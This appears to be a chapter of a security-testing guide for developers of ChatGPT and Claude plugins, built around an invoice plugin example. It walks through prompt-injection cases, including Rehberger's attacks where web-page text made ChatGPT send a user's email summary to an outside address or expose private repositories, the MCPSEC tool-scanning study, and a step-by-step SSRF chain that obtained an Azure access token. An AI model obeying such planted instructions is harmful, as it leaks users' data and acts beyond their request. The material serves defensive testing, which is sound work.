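### How many trials are enough

If the model follows a marker with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no forbidden call in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this probability is 5%. Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

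upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 4.9% for 60 clean trials and about 1.0% for 300. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a developer who wants a bound of 0.1% needs roughly 3,000 clean trials.

A small test can easily miss a low failure rate. If the model follows the marker 1% of the time, a test of 60 trials will come out clean in about 55% of cases. But an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63% for a 1% rate and 100 attempts. Anyone who can comment on invoices could plausibly leave a hundred comments over a few months, or one comment on the invoices of a hundred businesses.

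Both formulas require independent trials, but real attempts often aren't independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. The success rate probably varied widely between test cases, with some attacks succeeding almost immediately and others failing all 200 times.

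A plugin developer who tests one comment with one task 300 times mostly learns about that comment and that task. It is better to spread the 300 trials over, say, thirty combinations of field, task and wording, with ten repetitions of each. The 1.0% bound is still somewhat too optimistic, because the ten repetitions resemble each other, but it covers a wider range of situations.

The same system card shows that a clean result in one setting is weak evidence about others. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate. That bound applies only to the coding environment. With the graphical interface, the same model's rate was 17.8%, more than ten times as high.

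For the same reason, the bound doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. The calculation assumes that the next attempt is drawn at random from the tester's mix, but an attacker can test many wordings on their own account, discard those that fail, and send only the best one to the bakery. A plain marker will probably succeed less often than text that a skilled attacker has refined, so a clean marker test puts no upper limit on that attacker's success rate. A single forbidden call, however, confirms the flaw regardless of the rate.

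When the platform operator changes the model, the earlier trials no longer cover the system people are using. The new model may be more resistant in general and still fail on a task that the old one handled well. Permission settings change too. In July 2026, OpenAI's page for administrators listed the choices "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". By December, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* listed a different set, including one that approves low-risk actions automatically. The tester should save the model's name, the date and the permission setting with every result, and repeat the test when the model or the setting changes. A set of 60 trials is small enough to run after each model update, and would have a 95% chance of detecting a failure rate that had risen to 5%.

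### Choosing which tools to test first

At 300 trials per tool, a plugin with fifty tools needs 15,000 trials. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which tools to test first. Its system, MCPSEC, predicts which tools could pass hostile instructions to a model, using only the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas, without inspecting their code or calling them.

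First, MCPSEC has a language model guess where each tool gets its data and what happens to that data on the way to the model. Ordinary code joins these guesses into complete paths and discards any that don't connect. The language model then rates each path on four questions:

- Does the outsider's text arrive intact, or does the tool summarise or reduce it?
- Can a stranger write the text, or does this take an account or local access?
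- Can the output express an instruction, as free text can and a number cannot?
- Does anything filter the text?

For each path it considers dangerous, MCPSEC writes a short attack scenario for a person to check.

The researchers ran it on 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, it cost an average of $1.65 per server. They compared it with an agent that used the same model and had chances to revise its answers, but lacked MCPSEC's separate steps:

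| System | Tools flagged, of 177 | Confirmed vulnerable tools found, of 95 | Share of flags confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCPSEC with GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 66% |
| MCPSEC with Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 62% |
| MCPSEC with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 58% |
| Agent with GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 83% |

MCPSEC found 98.9% of the 95 confirmed tools, but it flagged 81% of all the tools it examined. A program that flagged every tool would have found all 95, and the DeepSeek version came close to flagging every tool. MCPSEC found 13 more confirmed tools than the agent but raised 45 more flags, which is reasonable if each flag leads to a marker test that takes little effort. The figures in the last column are minimums because the researchers did not show that the other 82 tools were safe. They couldn't test some without a paid account or a risk to other people, and they could neither confirm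 nor rule out a flaw in the others.

Evaluators assessed the 143 flagged tools in three stages, each with more evidence. From the descriptions alone, they judged 85% of the attack scenarios plausible. After reading the source code, they judged 73% plausible and another 2% partly plausible. They then ran the tools with harmless inputs, and in 104 cases (73%) outside content reached the output in a form that could carry an instruction. When a scenario failed, it was usually because the tool happened to return only an identifier, a count or a status. The evaluators were among the paper's authors, but at least two of them assessed each tool.

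To confirm a vulnerability, the researchers planted a harmless token, `MCPSEC-04993`, in a source they controlled, such as a message or the body of an issue. They then called the tool and checked whether the token appeared in the reply. If it did, they replaced the token with hostile text inside their own isolated copy of the server, so no hostile text reached a public service. Developers can copy the harmless-token check almost unchanged, and it is a good first step before the marker test.

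Zhang and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if such text can reach the model, whether or not any model follows it. They reason that compliance varies with the wording and the model, but the text's path to the model stays the same. By this definition, `search_invoices` is vulnerable as long as it returns comments in full. MCPSEC can therefore find the path, and the marker test then measures how often a particular model follows instructions that reach it that way.

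In one case, the researchers tested a complete attack path. MCPSEC had flagged `evaluate_script`, a tool which runs code in a web page and is part of Chrome's developer-tools server. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a page containing a planted instruction, and the agent used the tool to send fake login data stored in the browser to another server.

Twelve of the agent's 14 misses were in collaboration services, where it treated operations such as merging a pull request as trusted. MCPSEC examined each returned field separately and identified pull request titles and profile biographies as text written by other users. For the invoice plugin, this is a reason to put a marker in the customer's name as well as in the comment.

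MCPSEC's accuracy may be lower on private plugins. The 20 servers were popular and open source, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on their code even though the researchers did not provide it. MCPSEC also analyzes one tool at a time and cannot predict an attack that passes through two plugins.

### Requests from one plugin to another

In *ChatGPT Plugins*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's original plugins in 2023. Text on a web page caused ChatGPT to search for flights with Expedia's plugin. Rehberger suggested the name cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a journalist reproduced the result by adding a travel request to a copy of an article. ChatGPT summarised the article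 correctly, then started Expedia's plugin without asking.

An unwanted flight search does little damage, so Rehberger chose a more powerful plugin, Zapier's, which could read users' email. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it, add the summary to a web address, and open that address with a browsing plugin. This sent the summary to the owner of the address. Both plugins had carried out valid requests, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

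Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm such actions while logged in to Zapier. A confirmation link in the conversation would not have been enough without the login, because hostile text could have told ChatGPT to open it.

Other developers did not add such a step. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. Rehberger sampled a few of the 51 and found more with the same flaw, though this doesn't show how common the flaw was. One of them, Chat with Code, gave ChatGPT access to a user's GitHub account. Instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT use the plugin to turn all the user's private repositories public.

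The Chat with Code plugin was in the store despite OpenAI's confirmation rule. OpenAI removed it only after a user complained publicly that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue unprompted, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The post also warns that letting a plugin read data is dangerous, because ChatGPT offered several ways to pass that data on.

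To test for this, the developer installs a second test plugin whose replies contain the marker, gives the model a task that uses both plugins, and records the stages in the same way. It is worth swapping the roles afterwards, so that the invoice comment contains a request to use a harmless tool in the second plugin. This shows whether the invoice plugin can pass an attack on to other plugins.

### What current defences leave open

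The simplest defence is to return less text. OpenAI tells developers to include only the data that the current request needs, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same first step. `search_invoices` could return the number, date, amount and status by default, and leave comments to a separate tool that the model calls when the user asks about them. The marker test should then find fewer forbidden calls during ordinary summaries. The risk returns when the user asks to read the comments, and some risk remains even without them because the plugin can hardly omit customers' names, which are also free text.

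Filtering the text is less reliable, because attackers can rephrase an instruction until it passes. Of the 143 tools that MCPSEC flagged, 132 did nothing to clean outside text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that servers keep outside text in separate fields and record where it came from, so that the platform can distinguish it from the server's own text. This helps only if the platform uses that distinction.

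Server-side limits give the developer the firmest control. A rule that `send_invoice` may email only addresses on file with the accounting service stops the marker email no matter what the model outputs. But the café's own address is on file, so the café could use a comment to request another customer's invoice, and the server would send it. A stricter rule allows each invoice to go only to the customer it belongs to. The remaining risks are mostly nuisances, such as sending the café the same invoice ten times, and a limit on repeated emails would reduce them.

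Strict rules also block some legitimate requests, such as when the café's new bookkeeper needs a copy. The server could ask the bakery's owner to confirm these requests on the plugin's own website, as Zapier did. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, Saif said Zapier's method made the product worse to use and asked other plugin developers for a middle ground. Asking for confirmation only when an address is new might be a workable compromise, since most invoices go to customers whose addresses the accounting service already has.

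Confirmation inside ChatGPT is easier to use but offers weaker protection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: ask about everything, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow all actions. It gives sending an email as an example of an action that may require additional review, so `send_invoice` will often trigger a prompt under the first three settings. It may not trigger one under "allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some individual apps and accounts. The settings that allow reading without a prompt also allow the kind of leak Rehberger described, in which the model reads private data and discloses it in a web address.

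People also get used to approving requests. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user reports approving every request to update a Notion page and asks OpenAI for a way to skip them. That is one person's experience with low-risk changes, but someone who resends invoices all day could easily develop the same habit and miss an unfamiliar address. The marker test can't measure this habit because the tester knows what to look for.

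Sometimes the user is away when the model starts work. ChatGPT can now run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. An outsider can then write the hostile text and choose when the model reads it. The task pauses if an action needs approval, so the result of an attack depends on which actions the user has allowed in advance. OpenAI also requires the user to confirm each financial transaction separately in a process that the financial provider controls. This closely resembles Zapier's solution from 2023.

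Administrators of company workspaces can also set parameter constraints, which are rules on the arguments that the model may send to a tool. OpenAI's examples include restricting email recipients, sharing files only within the company's domain, and reading issues only from the company's own GitHub repositories. The platform enforces these rules. The model can see them in advance, so it can explain to the user why a request won't work.

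These constraints suit an internal email tool better than an invoice plugin, whose customers have addresses at hundreds of domains. The bakery's owner may not have a company workspace to set them in. The constraints also apply only to calls made through the platform. A developer can recommend suitable constraints to corporate customers but can't assume that anyone has set them.

As the platform operator, OpenAI trains its models to prioritize operator and developer instructions over text in documents, blocks some untrusted links, and monitors app activity for signs of attack. It says its safeguards do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

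As with the network block in the SSRF tests, the tester should run part of the marker test with the staging server's address rule switched off, to see how often the other defences stop the email. Testing the rule itself takes very few trials and no model. The tester calls `send_invoice` directly with the marker address, then with another customer's address, and checks that the server refuses both.

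## Platform review, and what can change after approval

Once the staging server rejects both of these calls, the invoice plugin's developer can consider publishing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both review plugins before listing them in their public directories, but neither company says it repeats most of the tests above. The developer can also still change the server's code after approval.

### From private testing to publication

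The developer first connects the server to ChatGPT privately. This used to require Developer Mode, a setting that lets a user call tools on servers OpenAI hasn't reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, developers can now add a server from the Plugins page after accepting a risk warning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* still lists the setting as a necessary step, so turning it on may help if the option to add a server doesn't appear. *ChatGPT Developer mode* also says Pro subscribers can use write tools, while *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* limits them to reading. If `send_invoice` doesn't work from a Pro account, the subscription may be the cause.

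OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* recommends starting with MCP Inspector, a program that lists a server's tools and calls them without a model. The developer then tries a fixed set of prompts in ChatGPT, including indirect requests, follow-ups, write actions and requests the plugin shouldn't handle. For each prompt, the developer records the tool, the arguments, the result and any request for approval. Follow-ups are also useful for security testing because they reuse identifiers from earlier replies, so a tester can swap company A's invoice number for one of company B's.

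During private testing, the server can stay on a private network behind a tunnel that OpenAI provides, but a directory submission needs a public HTTPS address. Testers should therefore repeat the tests with no token and with an expired token at the public address.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the submission:

1. The developer verifies their identity, as a person or a company. The directory shows the verified name.
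2. The developer uploads the plugin package as a ZIP file, without secrets or hooks. OpenAI checks its metadata and scans any skills, and the skill scans must finish successfully.
3. The developer proves control of the server's domain by placing a token from OpenAI at a fixed address on it.
4. OpenAI connects to the server and scans its tools.
5. The developer supplies five positive test cases, three negative ones, a video, release notes and a test account.
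6. The review team tests the plugin and sends its decision by email.
7. The developer chooses when to publish.

Setup errors block a submission, but the developer can send other automated findings to the review team for a decision. OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors* allows up to two hours for the skill scans, but OpenAI gives no estimate for the human review.

A positive case states a prompt, the tools it should trigger and the expected result. A negative case is a prompt on which the plugin should not act. OpenAI's examples for a notes plugin include "Show notes from a workspace I cannot access." This resembles the two-account test, but the reviewer types the prompt into ChatGPT, so if the model declines, the server receives no call and its authorisation check remains untested. OpenAI also asks for only one test account, which is too few for the two-account matrix.

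The test account creates a small risk because anyone who obtains its password can use it. It must work without a second login factor or access to a private network, and the developer has to keep it available for later reviews. The account should therefore belong to an invented company whose only customers have addresses the developer owns. The tester should use it as company A in the two-account matrix.

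OpenAI's submission portal can connect to servers that use OAuth, no login, or a mix of the two. It has no field for an API key, so a developer might declare a key-protected server as needing no login, which OpenAI forbids. The better solution is to add OAuth or ask OpenAI for help.

Reviewers also reject plugins that return personal data their privacy policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* suggests running a few realistic requests and listing every user-related field in the replies, including nested fields and debugging data. For the invoice plugin, this check could show that `search_invoices` returns the accounting service's internal account number with each invoice. The model doesn't need that number, which an attacker might use in a confused deputy attack.

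### Labelling the three tools

The tool scan copies each tool's annotations from the server. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* requires three of them to be set explicitly to true or false. `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool only retrieves, computes or previews something. `destructiveHint` is true if a write could have irreversible effects, such as deleting a record or sending a message. `openWorldHint` is true if the tool interacts with the public internet or an open-ended set of recipients, and can be false if the tool stays inside one private account.

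| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `search_invoices` | true | false | false | It reads records in one company's account |
| `fetch_attachment` | true | false | true | It downloads from outside hosts and changes nothing |
| `send_invoice` | false | true | true | Nobody can recall an email once it reaches an outsider |

The labels for `fetch_attachment` depend on how the developer wrote it. If it keeps a permanent copy of each download, it is not read-only, because OpenAI counts stored files as changes. If it can download only from a short list of approved hosts that hold only the company's own documents, `openWorldHint` could arguably be false, though true is the more cautious choice.

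OpenAI also counts a tool that writes logs as a write tool. Taken literally, this would mean that almost no tool on a server with an access log is read-only. OpenAI probably means tools that let the caller add log entries.

OpenAI's rules on explaining these labels changed during 2026. *Plugin submission errors* requires a written justification for every value on every tool, and a missing one produces the error `justification_required`, but the current guidelines have dropped this requirement. A justification never changed the label itself. If the server sent `readOnlyHint: false`, the tool kept that label even if the justification called it "functionally read-only". It still makes sense to keep the reasons with the test results, since the next person to edit the tool will need them.

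Suppose the developer copies the labels from `search_invoices` to `send_invoice` by mistake:

```json
{
  "name": "send_invoice",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The tool still sends email, but according to OpenAI, ChatGPT relies on `readOnlyHint` to recognise read-only tools and by default asks for confirmation only before write actions. If the bakery's owner allows reading without a prompt and the café's comment leads the model to call `send_invoice`, ChatGPT may make the call without asking. Its other safety checks might stop the email, but the owner would not get a chance to notice a strange address. Omitting the label would have been safer in private testing, because ChatGPT treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write action.

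When an administrator allows an app's read actions in a company workspace, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any read actions the developer adds later, according to OpenAI's whitepaper. If the developer later added `send_invoice` and mislabelled it as a read action, it could therefore become available even though the administrator had allowed no write actions. Claude has a similar weakness because Anthropic lets read-only tools run without confirmation for each call.

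To test a read-only label, the tester records the state of the staging system, calls the tool with several inputs, and compares the state before and after. The comparison should cover database rows, stored files, queued jobs and outgoing mail. Any lasting change outside the access log suggests the label is wrong. If a tool has several modes, the tester should call the tool in each one, because one irreversible mode makes the tool destructive.

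Another useful test is to deliberately give `send_invoice` the wrong labels on the staging server and repeat a few marker trials. ChatGPT may ask for approval less often, but the server should still reject the marker address.

### Testing the visual component

Suppose the invoice plugin displays its results as a table with a "Resend" button beside each invoice. ChatGPT runs this component in a sandboxed frame, a restricted part of the page that OpenAI controls. A content security policy (CSP) lists the domains the component may contact, and the browser blocks the rest. By default the component can reach only the plugin's declared MCP endpoints. OpenAI reviews any wider access and can revoke it.

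The developer can test the permitted domains by opening every view of the component with the browser's error console visible. Blocked requests appear there and show which domains the component needs. The developer can then have a staging copy request a file from a test host outside the permitted domains. The test host's log should stay empty, and a control request to a permitted host should succeed.

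Invoice comments need a different test, because a component can mistake a stranger's text for part of the page. The tester puts this in a comment:

```html
<img src="https://files.example.com/marker-31.png">
```

The component should display those characters as text. If `files.example.com` logs a request for the image, the component has treated the comment as HTML, and an attacker could add a false button or a misleading message in the same way. The image must be on a domain that the CSP permits. Otherwise the CSP blocks the request and hides the flaw, just as a network block can hide a broken SSRF check.

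Components can also send the model short updates that don't appear as messages in the conversation, which OpenAI calls whispers. If the owner selects an invoice, for example, the component can send a whisper that identifies it. Although OpenAI treats this content as untrusted, including the whole invoice gives the café's comment another way to reach the model. Sending only the invoice number avoids this. The tester should select the invoice that contains the marker and repeat the marker test from there.

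The server should apply the same checks to the "Resend" button as to any other call to `send_invoice`. A double click should produce one email, or at least a warning, since under OpenAI's guidelines, tools should be safe to retry where possible.

Embedded pages are harder to control because, if the component shows the accounting service's payment page inside a frame, the service can change that page at any time. OpenAI wants developers to limit such embeds to essential cases and requires a justification at submission, though it no longer requires one for annotations. The developer should first check whether an ordinary link would be enough. Anthropic allows embedded websites only in directory connectors with its Verified label, so a component intended for Claude must also work without them.

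Claude asks users before a component opens an outside link, unless the developer has declared the destination. Anthropic requires developers to own every site they declare, but the check compares only the `https` scheme and host name, not the path. If the developer declares `https://example.com` and that site has a page that redirects visitors to whatever address the link specifies, an attacker could use a link to that page to send users to another site without the prompt. Testers can adapt the redirect test from `fetch_attachment` to check for this, using a browser in place of the server.

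After a repair, the tester should wait before retesting in ChatGPT, which may show a cached component for up to an hour.

### Anthropic's labels and the limits of review

Anthropic usually lists a connector after only an automatic scan for policy compliance, and gives it a Community label. It may later move connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users to a slower review, in which people test how each tool functions. Connectors that pass get a Verified label, which developers cannot apply for separately. Connectors that users add themselves count as Custom, and Anthropic has not reviewed them.

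| | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic, Community | Anthropic, Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of domain control | Token on the server's domain | None required | None required |
| Checks | Automated scans, then the review team | Automatic scan | Automatic scan, then a functional test of each tool |
| Developer's tests | Eight written cases and a video | Confirmation of having run every tool | The same confirmation |
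| Test access | Account details in the portal | Not normally needed | A reviewer asks by email |
| Tool labels | Three explicit values | Title, and read-only or destructive label | Title, and read-only or destructive label |

Under its written criteria, Anthropic rejects tools that combine reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool with a parameter that selects which to do. No single label would be right for such a tool, and a user who allowed it to read without confirmation might also be allowing it to delete. OpenAI has a similar rule against general-purpose tools that run operations nobody listed for review. Anthropic also rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere. Scanning the description alone would not reveal what the fetched text contains.

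Neither operator presents review as proof of security. Anthropic describes a Verified connector as one that met its policy requirements at the time of review, and states that verification "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of Anthropic's page *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". The newer wording better describes a functional test. Because Anthropic chooses which connectors to review by usefulness, a popular connector with a weak server could get the label while a safe but obscure one stays in the Community group.

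OpenAI's clearest disclaimer is in its whitepaper, which states that it "does not vet or certify MCP custom apps", the servers that a company connects to its own workspace. OpenAI does review plugins in its public directory, but it still makes each organisation responsible for deciding whether an app is suitable. A developer who answers a customer's security questionnaire with "OpenAI approved it" is therefore claiming more than OpenAI does, and the results of the two-account matrix would be a better answer.

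### What can change after approval

When OpenAI scans a server, it stores a snapshot of the tool definitions (names, descriptions, schemas and annotations). OpenAI says it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation." ChatGPT uses the approved definitions to choose tools and write arguments, but it sends the calls to the developer's live server.

Earlier in 2026, changing a single description required a new version and a new review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, reported that ChatGPT kept using the old version of an edited description, even after the plugin was reinstalled. A reply in the thread confirmed that this was expected.

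OpenAI has since replaced that rule with what it calls continuous review. It scans each published server daily, and developers can request a scan sooner. A new tool becomes available once it passes automated checks, and a deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion. If a changed tool fails the checks, ChatGPT keeps using its old definition. Each tool passes or fails separately, so ChatGPT might combine a new `search_invoices` with an old `send_invoice`.

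These scans compare definitions, so they can miss a change in the code. For example, someone could steal the developer's password and add one line to `send_invoice` that sends a copy of every invoice to another address. The name, description, schema and labels would stay the same, so the comparison would flag nothing, although OpenAI also monitors apps in other ways. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, cites the postmark-mcp incident as evidence that a package with a clean history may not stay clean.

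The freedom to change server code after approval also lets an honest developer repair an SSRF flaw without waiting for review, so a rule that froze the code would delay such repairs. The developer can reduce the risk with a scheduled test on the live server. The test calls `send_invoice` for an invented company and counts outgoing messages at the mail provider. One call should produce one email to one address, and any other result should trigger an alert.

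A repair that changes the schema needs extra care because ChatGPT keeps using the old schema until the new definition passes review. If the developer fixes the address flaw by replacing the `email` argument of `send_invoice` with a customer number, for example, ChatGPT will still send an email address in the meantime. Rejecting every old-style call would break the tool for everyone, while accepting them without the new rule would leave the flaw in place. The server should accept the old format and apply the new rule to it, and the tester should send calls in both formats.

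When a company workspace connects its own server, ChatGPT instead freezes the tool list that an administrator approved, and later changes wait until an administrator reviews them. This protects the workspace from unexpected tool definitions, but not from changes in the server's code. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not notify administrators when a definition needs review. The developer should therefore tell corporate customers directly if a fix depends on a new definition.

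Anthropic controls changes to a listed server less tightly. According to Anthropic, a developer can add or change tools by deploying them, without resubmitting. An older page, *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current page omits this, and Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews without giving a timetable. Anthropic checks plugin packages more closely. It validates and scans each new commit in the branch it tracks, and keeps serving the last published version if the new one fails.

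### Pinned servers that still changed

Code can also change without any action by the developer. Most servers depend on dozens of packages written by other people, and the server's release number doesn't necessarily determine which versions of them are installed.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an example that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found in the company's lab. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server with an unchanged configuration, yet over five weeks the server used 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for login tokens and the MCP development kit.

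The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and starts it with one command. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency with a hash to verify the download. The launcher did not use this file. It installed the requested release and then chose versions for about 60 other packages from the public registry. Most starts reused a saved installation, but the launcher built a new one roughly every two days.

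For a Python version of the invoice server, the difference would look like this:

```sh
# Fixes the server's version, but not its dependencies
uvx --from invoice-mcp==1.4.2 invoice-mcp

# Installs the exact versions in the lock file, once
uv sync --frozen

# Starts that installation without the launcher
.venv/bin/invoice-mcp
```

Corelight repaired five servers by pinning each one to a specific commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times in total, and their package lists never changed.

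Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would download dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. Downloading at every launch is more severe because the server can change overnight, whereas a server that downloads at each build changes only when someone builds it. The 35 servers are not a random sample, and the test measured changed versions, not malicious code. However, in June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages in Python's public registry and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

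The invoice plugin runs on the developer's own infrastructure, so it is mainly exposed to package changes when the developer builds it. The developer can test for these changes by building the same release twice, a week apart, and checking that the two lists of installed packages are identical. If the plugin package also includes a local server, the developer should repeat the comparison on a user's machine, following the published installation instructions exactly.

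A fixed dependency list goes out of date, however. When Corelight fixed the dependency versions for one of its servers, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have installed that day, and some of them affected security. Anthropic's directory policy requires local servers to use reasonably current dependencies, so a developer who fixes the list still has to update it. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updated the next morning if the check finds one. A small company could automate the same check and treat each update to the lock file as a release with its own tests.

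### A release routine

Before each release, the developer saves the code version, the lock file and the tool list with the test results. The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat | OpenAI's review | Anthropic's review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of one tool | Direct tests of that tool, and its rows in the two-account matrix | None | None |
| Dependencies | One ordinary call per tool, the SSRF and login tests, and the package list | None | None for a remote server |
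| Login or permission code | All login tests and the whole two-account matrix | None, if the definitions stay the same | None |
| Description, schema or annotation | Tool selection, the marker test, and calls in the old and new formats | Automated check before the change goes live | None |
| New tool | Every test that applies to it | Automated check before users can call it | None, apart from the tool names on the listing |
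| Removed tool | A direct call by name, which the server should reject | Removal at the next scan | None, apart from the tool names on the listing |
| Component content at the same address | Hostile text, links and buttons | None | None |
| Permitted domains | Allowed and blocked requests | Automated check | None described |
| Skill or package description | Requests that should and shouldn't trigger the skill, and the marker test | New package version and review | Automatic validation and scan |
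| Server's host name | Everything, from the login onwards | New plugin, or a request to support | Possible review of the listing |

OpenAI's pages give different instructions for the last row. *Remote MCP server review requirements* tells developers to create a new plugin if the host name changes, while *Upload and submit your plugin* tells them to contact support for any change of address. According to Anthropic, existing Claude users keep connecting to the old address until they reinstall the connector, so the developer must keep the old server patched and its domain registered. If the registration lapses, a stranger could buy the domain and receive users' calls and the tokens sent with them.

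After deployment, the developer requests a scan from OpenAI and checks which definition of each tool is live. A tester then makes two requests through the published plugin from an ordinary account, one that should work and one that the server should refuse. If the release breaks calls that worked before, OpenAI advises rolling back the server instead of waiting for a review. But if the release also fixed a security flaw, rolling back restores the flaw, so the developer should first disable the affected tool on the server.

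## Flaws in the platform that a plugin developer can see

Once customers start using the invoice plugin, its server log may show behaviour that the developer can't fix, because the fault lies in ChatGPT. Ordinary users can't see some of these faults. This section calls a platform flaw "developer-visible" if a person can observe it only by controlling a plugin's configuration or the server that receives the platform's requests.

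The configuration includes the server's address, login settings, tool definitions and permitted domains. The definition depends on who can observe the flaw, so the victim could be another user or OpenAI itself. It excludes flaws in the plugin's own code, such as SSRF in `fetch_attachment`, and platform flaws that anyone can reproduce from an ordinary account with no plugin connected.

### What reaches the developer's server

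When the bakery's owner asks ChatGPT to resend an invoice, the owner sees an answer and perhaps an approval request. The developer's server receives the exact arguments, the headers with the access token, the `_meta` block and any repeated calls. If the developer also runs the login service, its log contains the redirect address, state value and proof key for every login.

This position is useful for investigating repeated calls. Suppose two identical `send_invoice` calls arrive a few seconds apart, although the owner asked only once. The model may have written the call twice, or the platform may have resent one call after a slow reply. The tester may not be able to tell which from the request's `id`, since it is just 1 in the sample call in *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*. Running the same task through OpenAI's API can help, because the tester can compare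 the calls in its output with the server's log.

On the staging server, the developer should save each request before the MCP library processes it, in case the library drops fields it doesn't recognise. A hash of each token is enough to tell two tokens apart without storing a working credential.

Five kinds of platform flaw can show up in these records:

| Kind of flaw | What the developer observes | Harmless explanation to rule out |
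| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to an internal or undeclared address | The platform contacts a host that the plugin never declared | Someone else, such as an internet scanner, contacted the host |
| Mishandled login or credential | Company A's token arrives on a call from company B's ChatGPT account | The tester's browser was still logged in as A when connecting B |
| Too much conversation data | An unrelated phrase from the conversation appears in a call | The tool's schema asks for background information |
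| Missing confirmation | A write call arrives before the user approves it | The account's settings allow the action without asking |
| Unenforced limit | A plugin does something that OpenAI says it cannot do | The limit doesn't cover that case |

### Jacob Krut and the cloud access token

The best-documented example of the first kind involves Actions, which custom GPTs used to reach outside services. Jacob Krut, a bug bounty hunter and security engineer at Open Security, found an SSRF flaw in Actions while building a custom GPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

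The builder of a custom GPT entered the address of the outside service and the header that would carry its API key. A "Test" button then sent a request to that address from OpenAI's own infrastructure. Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, describes how Krut turned this into access to a cloud credential:

1. The target was Azure's Instance Metadata Service, the internal address that supplies a cloud machine's credentials. The first attempt failed because Actions accepted only HTTPS addresses and the metadata service uses plain HTTP.
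2. Krut entered an HTTPS address on an outside domain that redirected to the metadata service. OpenAI's server followed the redirect, but Azure refused the request because it lacked the header `Metadata: true`.
3. Krut created an API key whose header name was `Metadata` and whose value was `true`. OpenAI's server sent this header along with the request.
4. The metadata service replied, and Krut obtained a valid access token for Azure's management interface.

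Azure requires that header as a defence against SSRF, since an attacker who controls only the request's address usually can't add headers. Actions let the developer set both. The HTTPS rule failed because OpenAI's server applied it to the address entered in the form but not to the redirect. `fetch_attachment` would fail the redirect test if it had the same flaw.

Krut said OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly. SecurityWeek could not establish whether OpenAI paid a bounty. Neither article describes the fix, so it is unclear whether it restricted redirects, headers or both. The articles also don't show how much damage the token could have done, which depends on the permissions of the machine's cloud identity. Neither reports that Krut used the token to check those permissions.

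Microsoft had a very similar flaw in Copilot Studio, its product for building custom assistants. Tenable's *SSRFing the web with the help of Copilot Studio* describes a redirect to the same kind of metadata service, whose data came back in a chat message. The researchers also retrieved access tokens. These two cases are a good reason to test redirects on any platform that lets developers choose an address, though they don't show how common the problem is.

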